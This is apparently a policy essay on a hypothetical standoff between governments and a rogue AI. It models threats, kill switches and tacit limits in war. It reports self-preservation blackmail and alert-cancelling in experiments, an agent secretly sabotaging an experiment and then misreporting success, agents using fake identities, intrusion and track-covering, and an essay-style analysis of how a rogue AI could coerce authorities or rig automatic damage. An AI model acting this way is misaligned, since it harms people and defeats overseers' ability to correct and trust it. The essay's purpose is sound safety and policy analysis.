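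Vermeer suggests combining measures, for example by using software to remove copies of the AI and then restricting the internet to keep the remaining ones from spreading. Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable answer to an AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis matters most. Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate in advance, which would allow many local responses in place of one destructive global one. Without plans, officials would have to improvise in an emergency meeting like the ones that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) simulate in *Infinite Potential*.

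These conclusions concern an extreme case, in which the AI threatens a catastrophe and may be able to survive without human maintainers. They are also about whether each measure would disrupt or defeat the AI, but threatening a measure can work even if carrying it out would do neither. For example, the AI may accept a deal to avoid losing nine-tenths of its computing power if that loss would set back its goals badly enough, even though it could survive on the remaining tenth.

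### Making a costly threat believable

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes kill switches as a form of leverage. This leverage depends on the AI believing that people would use the switch, which it has reason to doubt if the switch would also cut off their hospitals.

Suppose the AI is causing damage that will cost the authorities an amount L if it continues. A shutdown would cost them c, and has a chance s of ending the damage. If they do nothing, they lose L. If they go ahead, they lose c, and they also lose L whenever the shutdown fails. Going ahead is better if

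c + (1 − s)L < L, which means that c < sL.

An AI that knows these values should believe the threat only when L is greater than c / s. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Measure | Cost to people (c) | Chance of success (s) | Believable if the damage exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to known sites | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Shut down the grid without preparation | 40 | 0.4 | 100 |
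| Shut down the grid with good backups | 10 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Use a nuclear pulse | 500 | 0.1 | 5,000 |

If losing two payment systems will do 30 units of damage, the AI should believe a threat to cut power to the known sites but not a threat to shut down an unprepared country. Backups would make the larger threat believable too. Hospitals could keep more fuel, water companies could train staff to run pumps by hand, and shops could accept payments offline. The damage estimate should also include any further demands that giving in would invite, so threats against an AI that has already broken one agreement may be more believable.

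Backups also partly counteract this effect, because the AI's attack on the banks does less harm if shops can take payments offline. Suppose good backups reduce the damage from 30 to 12. The authorities would then have no reason to shut down the grid, since that would do more damage (25), and the AI would know it. But they would also have less reason to meet its demands. Resilience may therefore help people more by weakening the AI's threats than by strengthening the authorities' threat to shut down the grid.

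The authorities could also make a shutdown automatic, so that nobody has to decide to accept the harm it would cause. OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems, according to Axios, and its models already stop producing output if its central system fails. This kind of automation is reasonable for one company's research, but an automatic national blackout would be much more dangerous. A false alarm could kill hundreds of people, and an AI that found a way to trigger the blackout could use it as a weapon.

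In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider resilience in conflicts between states, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks, so that a rival has less to gain by starting a war. The same reasoning could apply to a rogue AI if it also weighs what it would gain against what it would lose.

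*AI Takeover Failsafes* notes that separating power, water and payment systems from outside networks would be expensive and make them somewhat less efficient, so operators resist it. But *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also stop a state, company or criminal from using an obedient one to seize power.

If people build backups during the standoff, the AI can see its position getting worse, which gives it the motive for preventive war that Goldstein attributes to humans. Adding the backups gradually would reduce the danger, because small shifts in power leave more room for a deal than sudden ones. Finishing them before any standoff begins would avoid most of the danger, though an AI still in hiding might also foresee its position weakening.

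## What an AI could threaten, and what incidents so far show

The AI in the standoff has the same problem as the authorities, because its threat against the two banks works only if people believe that it can stop the payments, that it will if they refuse its demand, and that it won't if they give in.

Suppose the harm would cost the authorities H and meeting the demand would cost them D. They put the chance that the AI is able to do the harm at a, and the chance that an able AI would go ahead after a refusal at r. They also see a chance b that the harm will come even if they give in. Refusing then costs them arH on average, and giving in costs D + bH, so they do better to give in if

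D < (ar − b)H

Suppose that losing both payment systems would do 30 units of damage, as in the earlier example, with a = 0.9, r = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The authorities should then make any concession that would do less than 0.52 × 30 = 15.6 units of damage. If they come to think that the AI would probably attack anyway (b = 0.6), the limit falls to 3.6. Even if they were also certain that it could and would stop the payments after a refusal, the limit would rise only to 12, so a more credible threat can't fully make up for their distrust.

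### From secrets to power grids

The kinds of harm an AI could threaten do differently on these tests.

| Threat | Can it do the harm? | Will it, if people refuse? | Will it hold back, if they obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose secrets | Easy to prove with a sample | Publishing is cheap, but uses up the secret | Nobody can check that it has deleted every copy |
| Show that it has access to a system, and threaten to use it | Proven, until defenders close the route | Getting in doesn't show that it would do damage | It may have kept another way in |
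| Interrupt a service | Hard to doubt once the service has stopped | It is already doing the harm | People can see the service return, though it could stop again |
| Disable infrastructure that people depend on | Hard to prove without doing much of the damage | Doubtful if the AI runs on the same power supply | Broken equipment stays broken whatever the AI promises |

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, recalls that most people weren't worried, because they knew it couldn't do any of this. Krueger argues that AI now can, since an AI agent can do whatever a person can do on a computer. That changes the answer to the first question in the table, but not to the other two.

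A secret also tends to give leverage over a person rather than a government. An official with an affair to hide might delay an order to delete the copies, but colleagues could overrule the official, or the official could end the blackmail by confessing. Interrupting a service suits coercion better, because the AI can stop the harm when people comply, and people can see that it has stopped.

### An AI that is about to lose

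Attacking a grid that its own copies run on would harm the AI, and more so if it needed the people who depend on that grid. Suppose an attack would knock out 60% of the AI's computing power and have an even chance of making the authorities call off the deletions. If it failed, they would delete every remaining copy. On average, the AI would keep 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%, of its present computing power.

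If the authorities have a 10% chance of finding and deleting all of the AI when it holds back, holding back is worth 0.9. Attacking is worth only 0.2, so the authorities have little reason to believe a threat to attack. If their chance of deleting it rises to 90%, holding back is worth only 0.1 and attacking becomes the better choice. The two options are worth the same at 80%. For an AI with only a tenth of its computing power on that grid, attacking would be worth 0.45, and the two would be equal at 55%.

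So as the authorities win, the AI's threat becomes more believable. But each site they close also reduces the AI's ability to carry out the threat, and they may not know which effect is larger. As with a takeover attempt, giving the AI a better alternative would reduce the danger. In the first case, an allowance of computing power worth 0.25 would be enough, if the AI trusted the authorities not to take it away.

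In this example, even an AI about to be deleted would gain nothing from an attack that had no chance of changing the authorities' minds, so having nothing to lose isn't in itself a reason to attack. The AI could try to get round this by setting up damage that would follow automatically when its copies stopped running. Like an automatic national blackout, that arrangement could be triggered by accident, possibly by an ordinary power cut.

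### What ransomware shows

Criminals already use computers for a limited form of coercion. In a ransomware attack, they encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Many also steal files and threaten to publish them.

On 7 May 2021 a group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States. The attack hit the company's business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline because it couldn't tell how far the intruders had got. It soon paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, but the group's decryption tool was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. By the time the pipeline restarted on 12 May, drivers had emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

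DarkSide had apparently not wanted a national emergency. It said its aim was to make money, not to create problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets in future. About a week after the attack, it said it had lost access to its servers and was closing. In June the Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom. Like DarkSide, an AI that meant to freeze one bank might do far more damage than it had planned if other banks shut down their own systems as a precaution.

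Fewer ransomware victims now pay. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware groups for victims, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. When the criminals had stolen files but encrypted nothing, 19% paid. The security company Sophos, which surveys organisations whose data criminals have encrypted, put the share at about half in its 2025 report, so the share depends heavily on which victims are counted.

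Ransomware criminals' promises to unlock files are much more reliable than their promises to delete stolen ones. Coveware found that 98% of the victims who paid in late 2019 received a working decryption tool. But when police seized the LockBit group's servers in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid. This fits the difference between interrupting a service and exposing a secret, since victims can check whether their files open again but not whether the thief has kept a copy.

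Reputation explains much of why ransomware groups keep their word. A group that sends working decryption keys can expect the next victim's negotiator to know it. Suppose a group earns 1 from each victim by keeping its word, but could get 1.5 from one victim by demanding money twice, after which nobody would pay it again. With a 90% chance of another victim each time, honesty earns an expected total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If this is the last victim, honesty earns only 1. Cheating earns more whenever the chance of another victim is below one in three.

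Something like this happened in 2024. UnitedHealth, which owns the American health-payments company Change Healthcare, paid a $22 million ransom to a group called ALPHV. The group's leaders apparently kept the money and disappeared. The partner who had carried out the attack said they still had the stolen data, and a second group soon demanded another payment.

The AI in the standoff has no earlier victims who could confirm that it keeps its word. If the dispute is over its survival, it may not expect any later ones either, so, like ALPHV, it would have little reason to protect its reputation. It could build some trust during the conflict by asking for one server, restoring one bank and waiting, but a patient AI might do this only to cheat on a larger deal later. The authorities may have more reason to protect their reputation, because they will probably face other AIs that could read about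 how they treated this one.

### Blackmail in experiments

The cases below can help indicate whether AI systems make demands, keep harm in reserve as a threat, or show restraint, but none was a standoff between rival powers. The experiments used fictional scenarios, and in the real incidents people could refuse the AI or cut it off without losing much.

The most direct evidence of AI models making threats comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody told the models to use blackmail, but the researchers had written the story to leave them few other ways of preventing the replacement.

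| Model | Share of runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs, in a version that the researchers had adapted for it.

These messages had all the parts of a coercive threat: a demand that the executive cancel the replacement, a harm not yet inflicted, and an implied promise to keep his secret if he complied. He had good reason to believe that the model could expose him, but less reason to expect it to stay silent afterward, because it would still have the emails. The model was also in the position of a side about to lose, because it was due to be replaced. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, blackmail nearly disappeared.

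In another of the 2025 scenarios, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Krueger cites the result as evidence that AI systems were willing to kill to survive. In Schelling's terms, cancelling the alert was brute force, because the model made no demands.

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. This makes it hard to say how often the model would blackmail someone outside a test, or how much a later improvement in test results means.

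*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its new scenarios turned up other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. The project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post in the team's discussion channel, and the experiment will run that night.

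In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. Instead, it secretly altered the run so that the disputed step would have no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Like cancelling the job, making a threat would have alerted the team to look for a problem.

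Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. The other eleven models also interfered in some runs, but they told the team in all but one of these. Often they put the job on hold, a mild step that people can easily reverse and that leaves people free to respond. This looks more like restraint than anything in the blackmail tests does. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and they warn against using the rates to rank models.

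### The rejected contribution

In early 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing graphs. A volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

If that was the aim, publishing first was a poor way to pursue it, because the maintainer had already suffered the harm and couldn't avoid it by giving in. At most, he might have worried about a second article. He didn't accept the code, and the agent later posted an apology. The person who set up the agent stayed anonymous, so it is hard to judge how far the agent's instructions encouraged the attack.

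Krueger groups the matplotlib case with two others from the same period and calls them a pattern. In one, an agent kept deleting the emails of a safety director at Meta while she told it to stop. In the other, a Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Both agents acted against their operators' wishes, but neither seems to have demanded anything, so only the matplotlib case resembles coercion.

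### Fake accounts in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a more determined attempt to pressure a maintainer in July 2026. It had tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

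In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. UK AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, ended all the runs within an hour, and found no resulting harm.

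The agent sought the maintainer's approval, but UK AISI describes no threat. It used the invented people to make approval seem reasonable, which is deception. Coercion would have required the maintainer to know that the agent could hurt him, whereas this agent tried to seem harmless. UK AISI concludes that it was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, although the agent sometimes behaved the same way with the right instructions.

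Mythos 5 had described the people it was deceiving as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access to test whether that belief explained the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

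A direct instruction therefore restrained the model far more than evidence of harm did. Some models dropped one target after considering the harm, but then attacked the maintainer. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

They also asked the models directly about the maintainer. Six of the seven often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This matters because a threat depends on a promise to hold back if the demands are met. Authorities might ask a copy of the AI whether it would leave the banks alone after a deal, and its answer could be sincere but still a poor guide to what it would do in the middle of a long, difficult task.

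### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems. An estimated 30% to 40% of the problems were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had started exchanging messages through a shared system. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

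Most of the agents wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could make cheating look legitimate. They mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, and they could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours. The agents took the information they wanted, and Wijk and colleagues describe no demands on Hugging Face or OpenAI and no threats to either.

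Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90% of those active on the message board while the attack was growing took part. One declined because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

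The attack ended without a settlement. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. In the reactions that Wijk and colleagues quote, agents that found they had lost access mostly waited for it to return or told the others that it no longer worked. None of these reactions shows an attempt to punish Hugging Face, but the agents had never been using their access as leverage. OpenAI has since said, according to Axios, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

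Some of the agents' choices resemble those of a losing side. The group needed members to run experiments on the scorer that would probably end their own chance of passing. Several volunteers thought they had already spoiled that chance by seeing an answer obtained through cheating. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still expected to pass, removed its experiment minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its score too high.

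These agents risked a test score and the rest of their run, so their behavior is only loosely comparable to a fight for survival. It does suggest that if a copy cared more about what the group could accomplish than about its own survival, threatening to delete that one copy might achieve little, and the authorities would have to threaten the group's aim instead.

The authorities would also need to know whether the group could keep a bargain. The Hugging Face agents developed rules for holding back and for vetoing one another's plans, and sometimes followed them carefully, but at other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Anyone could post under any name, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published keys for this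 by the end of 13 July. A signature could show the authorities which copy had agreed to leave the banks alone, but not whether the other copies would do the same.

Much of this account is based on work by AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and accepting the attackers' point of view too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

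## Whether tacit limits and escalation ladders would carry over

By the second week of the standoff, each side would probably still be holding something back. The AI could move on from banks to hospitals, and the authorities could bomb sites they had only blacked out. States at war have often stopped short of such steps without negotiating, by observing tacit limits that each side keeps because it expects the other to keep them too. Goldstein's claim that a war with an AI would become total depends on there being no such limits.

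### How a limit holds without an agreement

People can often coordinate without talking, as Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960). In one puzzle, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100, and received it only if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, two commanders each sent troops to a line on a map, and could avoid a clash only by choosing the same line. Of 45 people, 28 drew their line along the river, and almost everyone else drew a line that nobody else had chosen.

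The map had several roads but only one river, which made the river a focal point. The river could serve as the stopping place even if it favored one side, because there was no other line both commanders could count on. A river also lets an army give ground without seeming to collapse. Troops who fall back to it can expect the enemy to believe they will make a stand there, but if they retreat a mile further, no particular place stands out as the next one where they would stop.

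Schelling's work suggests three tests for a proposed limit. It should be conspicuous, so that each side knows the other has noticed it. It should be all-or-nothing, because a limit on amounts invites argument over whether slightly more is acceptable. And each side should be able to answer a breach in kind, which gives both a reason to observe the limit.

The restraint on gas in the Second World War passes all three tests. Schelling thought "no gas" was almost the only rule the armies could have agreed on silently. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and each side could only have guessed at the other's answers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned chemical weapons in war, but Schelling thought the ban merely supplied a rule that both sides could keep if they chose. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration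 between adversaries* (2026) reprints this passage among long extracts from *Arms and Influence*. The European armies kept the rule because each could reply with gas of its own. Japan used gas in China, whose forces had little means of replying. A reader's comment under the post gives a more practical explanation for the restraint in Europe, which is that gunners preferred high explosive because gas shells were useful only briefly and in the right weather.

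Some limits in the Korean War were geographic. American bombing stopped at the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and the other side spared the vital area around Pusan and American bases in Japan. Neither side used nuclear weapons, and Schelling argued that no limit short of complete non-use would have been stable, since a side that had used ten would have no clear reason not to use an eleventh. Their non-use in Korea set a precedent that made later leaders more reluctant to use them.

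In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), the American defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed a limit for a much larger war. He said that if the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim to destroy Soviet military forces and not the population, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society later. He argued that this would give an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities. The speech caused a furor, and McNamara soon played the idea down.

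The "no cities" limit has never been tested. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), Schelling warned that an attack on military targets would be noisy, and the enemy might not be able to tell what it was aimed at. The attack could also press the enemy to use its remaining weapons before losing them. An AI losing several sites a night would also struggle to tell whether the authorities meant to weaken it or destroy it.

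### Ladders and shared risk

In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* links his change of mind to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation one step at a time. In *On Escalation*, published in 1965, Kahn arranged the possible steps as an escalation ladder with 44 rungs.

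The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965) summarised the bottom rung of Kahn's ladder as a stage where neither side takes the other's demands seriously. On the top rung, "spasm war", a country fires everything it has. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The New York Review of Books places the frugal use of nuclear weapons at rung 21, so more than half of the ladder describes nuclear wars of increasing severity. Kahn argued, provocatively, that leaders would still have choices to make and places to stop even after the first nuclear explosion.

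Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes that Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to thinking, not as a template for every crisis. It adds that a side is especially likely to keep escalating when its existence is threatened or when it is losing at the current level of fighting. Both conditions would apply to an AI whose copies are disappearing, and the authorities might believe that their own existence was threatened.

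An escalation ladder helps only if each side can tell which rung the other is on. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a political blog, argues that Schelling wrongly assumed both sides would interpret the use of force in much the same way. In its example, an attacker destroys a quarter of Hanoi and spares the rest to show both power and restraint, but the people being bombed may see only the destruction. Tow (2026), in *What Kahn Got Wrong*, applies this criticism to the ladder itself, arguing that it works only when the two sides' worlds are similar enough for them to understand each other's signals. If the authorities blacked out one data centre for an hour as a mild warning, an AI that had never seen a government hold back might take it for the first of many blackouts.

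Schelling also studied steps whose results nobody fully controls. In brinkmanship, a side deliberately raises the risk of a disaster that both want to avoid, and waits for the other to back down. He compared this to two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but one can walk closer to the edge, where either might slip. A side can therefore use the risk of a disaster as a threat even when the disaster itself would be too harmful to threaten outright. A government that would never choose a national blackout might still let a crisis continue that could cause one.

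Suppose the authorities get 0.6 of what is in dispute if the AI gives way, 0.4 if they concede, and 0.1 if the crisis slips into total war. Each day of waiting carries a risk r of that slip. They think there is an even chance that the AI will give way tomorrow, and plan to concede if it doesn't. Waiting one more day is then worth

(1 − r) × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) + r × 0.1 = 0.5 − 0.4r

which is more than the 0.4 from conceding now as long as r is below 25%. A risk of 3% a day looks easily worth taking. But if the AI doesn't give way and the authorities repeat the same reasoning every morning for a month, the chance of total war reaches 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%.

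Brinkmanship needs a danger that both sides share. A spreading failure of the payment system would hurt people immediately, but might hurt the AI only through the government's reaction. If the AI's copies couldn't always communicate, one of them might attack without permission, which would be a different source of uncontrolled risk. The AI could also program itself to attack the grid with a fixed probability each day. This would be the purest form of Schelling's device, but the authorities couldn't see the program and would have to trust the AI's claim about the probability.

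### When restraint pays

Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a coordination game with these payoffs.

| | The other side stays limited | The other side goes total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay limited | 0.4 | 0 |
| Go total | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so each must estimate the chance, q, that the other will hold back.

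Staying limited is worth 0.4q.

Going total is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.2q.

Restraint is therefore the better choice only if 0.4q > 0.1 + 0.2q, or q > 50%. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but it is milder than the one caused by an AI's expected growth. Once each side is confident that the other will hold back, neither gains by breaking the limit, so they don't need anyone to enforce it. They still need a reason for that confidence, which focal points can supply.

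The result is sensitive to the numbers, which Goldstein chose for illustration. If the payoff from going total alone were 0.45, going total would be worth 0.1 + 0.35q, and restraint would require q to be above 200%, so no amount of trust would make restraint worthwhile in a single round. Restraint would fail even if only one side were in this position, because the other can foresee the attack and has to prepare for it. An AI that could disable a government's response with one surprise attack might be in this position even if the government was not.

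Backups could make restraint easier to sustain. If they let a side that held back alone keep 0.05 instead of 0, the original threshold would fall from 50% to 33%, because misplaced trust would do less damage. Repeated rounds would also help, even when going total alone yields 0.45. If a side breaks the limit, it gains 0.45 once, and both sides then get 0.1 in every later round. Restraint yields 0.4 a round for as long as it lasts, so it is better whenever the chance of another round is above one in seven. But this works only if the victim can still hit back, and it might not survive a successful surprise attack.

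### The missing focal points

Goldstein argues that the features states have used to set limits in war have no counterpart on the AI's side. Governments spare enemy civilians partly to protect their own, but an AI that can do any job may have no civilians. They avoid destroying farms and homes because they have farms and homes too, while an AI may have no territory. Its hardware might be in human cities, so attacking it could kill the people a limit was supposed to protect. Distance weakens an army much more than it weakens a program. Even the distinction between nuclear and other weapons might matter little to an AI that germs can't infect and that keeps copies of itself in many places.

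The two sides would also have no equivalent of the Geneva Conventions. Goldstein adds that tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have just treated you, can't take their place, because it requires some agreement on which human act matches which act by the AI. For example, the two sides would have to agree on how many deleted copies of the AI equal a day without card payments.

This makes a strong case that familiar limits won't carry over unchanged, but a weaker one that the sides would find no limits. Schelling thought that focal points depend on shared culture, and that poets might be better than logicians at finding them. Today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including poetry, military history and Schelling's own work. They can identify the Yalu on a map and explain what a white flag means. A model with strange goals might still correctly predict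 which line a human government would find obvious.

States observed tacit limits in Korea because they had little chance of negotiating explicit ones, but the AI in the standoff could propose a list of forbidden targets. Schelling found that even people who can talk to each other are drawn to obvious solutions, because each needs a reason to stop conceding at one point and not another. Still, messages would remove much of the guesswork about which acts each side would treat as equivalent. The two sides would then have to trust each other to keep to the list.

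Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetries in advance. One proposal adapts an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. Szilard wanted the United States to announce a list stating how large a Soviet city it would destroy in return for an attack on each country under its protection. According to the extracts in Isegoria, Szilard expected the Soviet Union to destroy an American city in reply, and saw America's willingness to accept this as proof of its resolve. Goldstein's version would match each human city to a cluster of computers.

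A list like this would settle what counts as a response in kind, but it would also let a side attack a city if it accepted the listed retaliation. An AI with many clusters might decide that attacking a particular city was worth losing one of them, and it would then be acting within the published rules. A flat rule of "no cities" has the advantage of allowing no such exception.

Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a physical territory, such as Antarctica. An ocean makes a good boundary. Schelling thought the water between Taiwan and mainland China helped stabilise the line between the two Chinese governments, because everyone could see what crossing it meant. But the border would protect people only if the AI kept nearly everything it valued inside the territory, and hidden copies in other countries would make the territory look like a decoy. People would also have to watch a potential enemy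 grow there, which would bring back the motive for preventive war.

Goldstein also proposes a clear division between civilian and military AIs. Human soldiers wear uniforms, and civilians need months of training to become soldiers. But an AI copy that schedules deliveries could be attacking a bank within hours, so the division would be only as reliable as the inspections used to verify it.

Governments could announce, before any crisis, which limits they would observe. In one of Schelling's examples, a parachutist idly remarks before an accident that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. His companion thinks the idea is stupid, but goes to the hill when they are separated because it is the only proposal either of them has heard. A published limit could work in the same way even if the AI never replied to it, or did not exist when it was published.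 Schelling also explained that governments might refuse to publish limits because promising a limited war could embolden an opponent whose caution comes from expecting any war to be unlimited.

### Limits the two sides might try

Four possible limits do rather differently on Schelling's tests.

| Limit | Conspicuous? | All-or-nothing? | Answerable in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No killing | Yes for an explosion, less so for deaths after an outage | Only if both sides count indirect deaths in the same way | Not directly, since the AI has no people |
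| No attack on power or water | Yes, though ordinary failures can look like attacks | Yes, if it covers every supply | Yes, because both need electricity and many data centres need water |
| Pause copies but never delete them | Only if the AI can check | Yes | Yes, if the AI freezes services without destroying records |
| Stay within one network or country | Borders are, but movement between networks often isn't | Clear on a map, unclear for software | Partly, since the authorities could confine their search too |

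A ban on killing would matter most to people, but it would be hard to apply because deaths from an outage, like those in New York in 2003, may show up only in later statistics. An AI could cause a similar outage and deny having killed anyone, or it might not know that it had. The authorities could also break the ban by causing a blackout.

A rule protecting power and water would avoid much of that argument, since people notice a power cut immediately. But cutting the electricity to data centres is one of the authorities' best weapons, so they would probably want an exception for sites where the AI was running. The AI might then claim an exception for government buildings. The rule would then be "some power cuts", which has the same difficulties as "some gas".

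The distinction between pausing and deleting looks more promising. The authorities would switch copies off and store them, while the AI would freeze accounts but leave the records intact. Each side could then undo what it had done, which would keep a settlement valuable. Similarly, armies have long kept prisoners alive so that they can exchange them for their own.

The AI would need some way to tell whether a copy had been stored or wiped, since it would hear nothing from either. The authorities could briefly restart a copy that the AI chose at random, or give the drives to a country that both sides trusted. Storing copies would also preserve an enemy that could return to the fight if someone stole the drives. And the authorities would have to give up deletion, which is much of what the AI was demanding. They might accept that as a temporary rule but refuse it as a permanent settlement.

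Keeping the conflict inside one country would be difficult once the AI had rented servers in several. A narrower limit might work at first, with the AI targeting only the two banks and the authorities acting only against servers they had already found. But if a copy of the AI fled to a new server, it would immediately be unclear whether the limit allowed the authorities to follow it.

A fifth limit, that neither side attacks the channel through which they negotiate, passes all three tests quite easily. Both sides know where the channel is, it either works or doesn't, and each depends on the other's end of it. In 1847 the American general Winfield Scott halted outside Mexico City, partly because an assault might have scattered the Mexican officials and left nobody to make peace. Authorities who deleted the copy of the AI they were talking to, or cut it off from the other copies, would run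 the same risk of having nobody to make peace with.

### Limits between unlike opponents

History offers more support for lopsided limits than Goldstein's argument implies. In the Korean War, one side withheld nuclear weapons while the other spared Pusan, and nobody had to calculate how the two concessions compared in value. Schelling concluded that sides bargaining without communicating may have to accept a rule that favours one of them, because it is the only rule they can both find. The ability to retaliate in kind therefore seems helpful, but not essential, to maintaining a limit.

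Limits have also survived between a state and an armed group. In April 1996, after weeks of fighting, Israel and Hezbollah accepted a written understanding that armed groups in Lebanon would not fire rockets into Israel and Israel would not attack Lebanese civilians. There were many breaches, and a committee of five countries heard complaints about them, but the fighting stayed mainly in southern Lebanon until Israel withdrew in 2000. The two sides had very different weapons and organisations, but both had civilians to protect, which an AI might not. The understanding was also explicit and backed by outside powers.

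Limits can also fail between very similar opponents. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany both hoped to restrict in the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and gas. Only the restriction on gas held. Legro attributed the difference mainly to the culture of the armed services. Germany's navy believed in submarine warfare against trade and Britain's air force believed in bombing, while neither army was very enthusiastic about gas.

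An AI's training might play a similar part to the long-held habits of military officers. Mythos 5, for instance, responded much better to an instruction not to attack than to evidence that attacking would hurt a real person. If that pattern is general, an AI might keep to a limit it had learned as a rule more reliably than to one it had to work out from the harm it was doing. But a misaligned AI in open conflict with its developer might ignore the developer's rules. Legro's finding also applies to the authorities. A government whose agencies had practised only one response to a rogue AI would probably use that response, whatever limit its leaders preferred.

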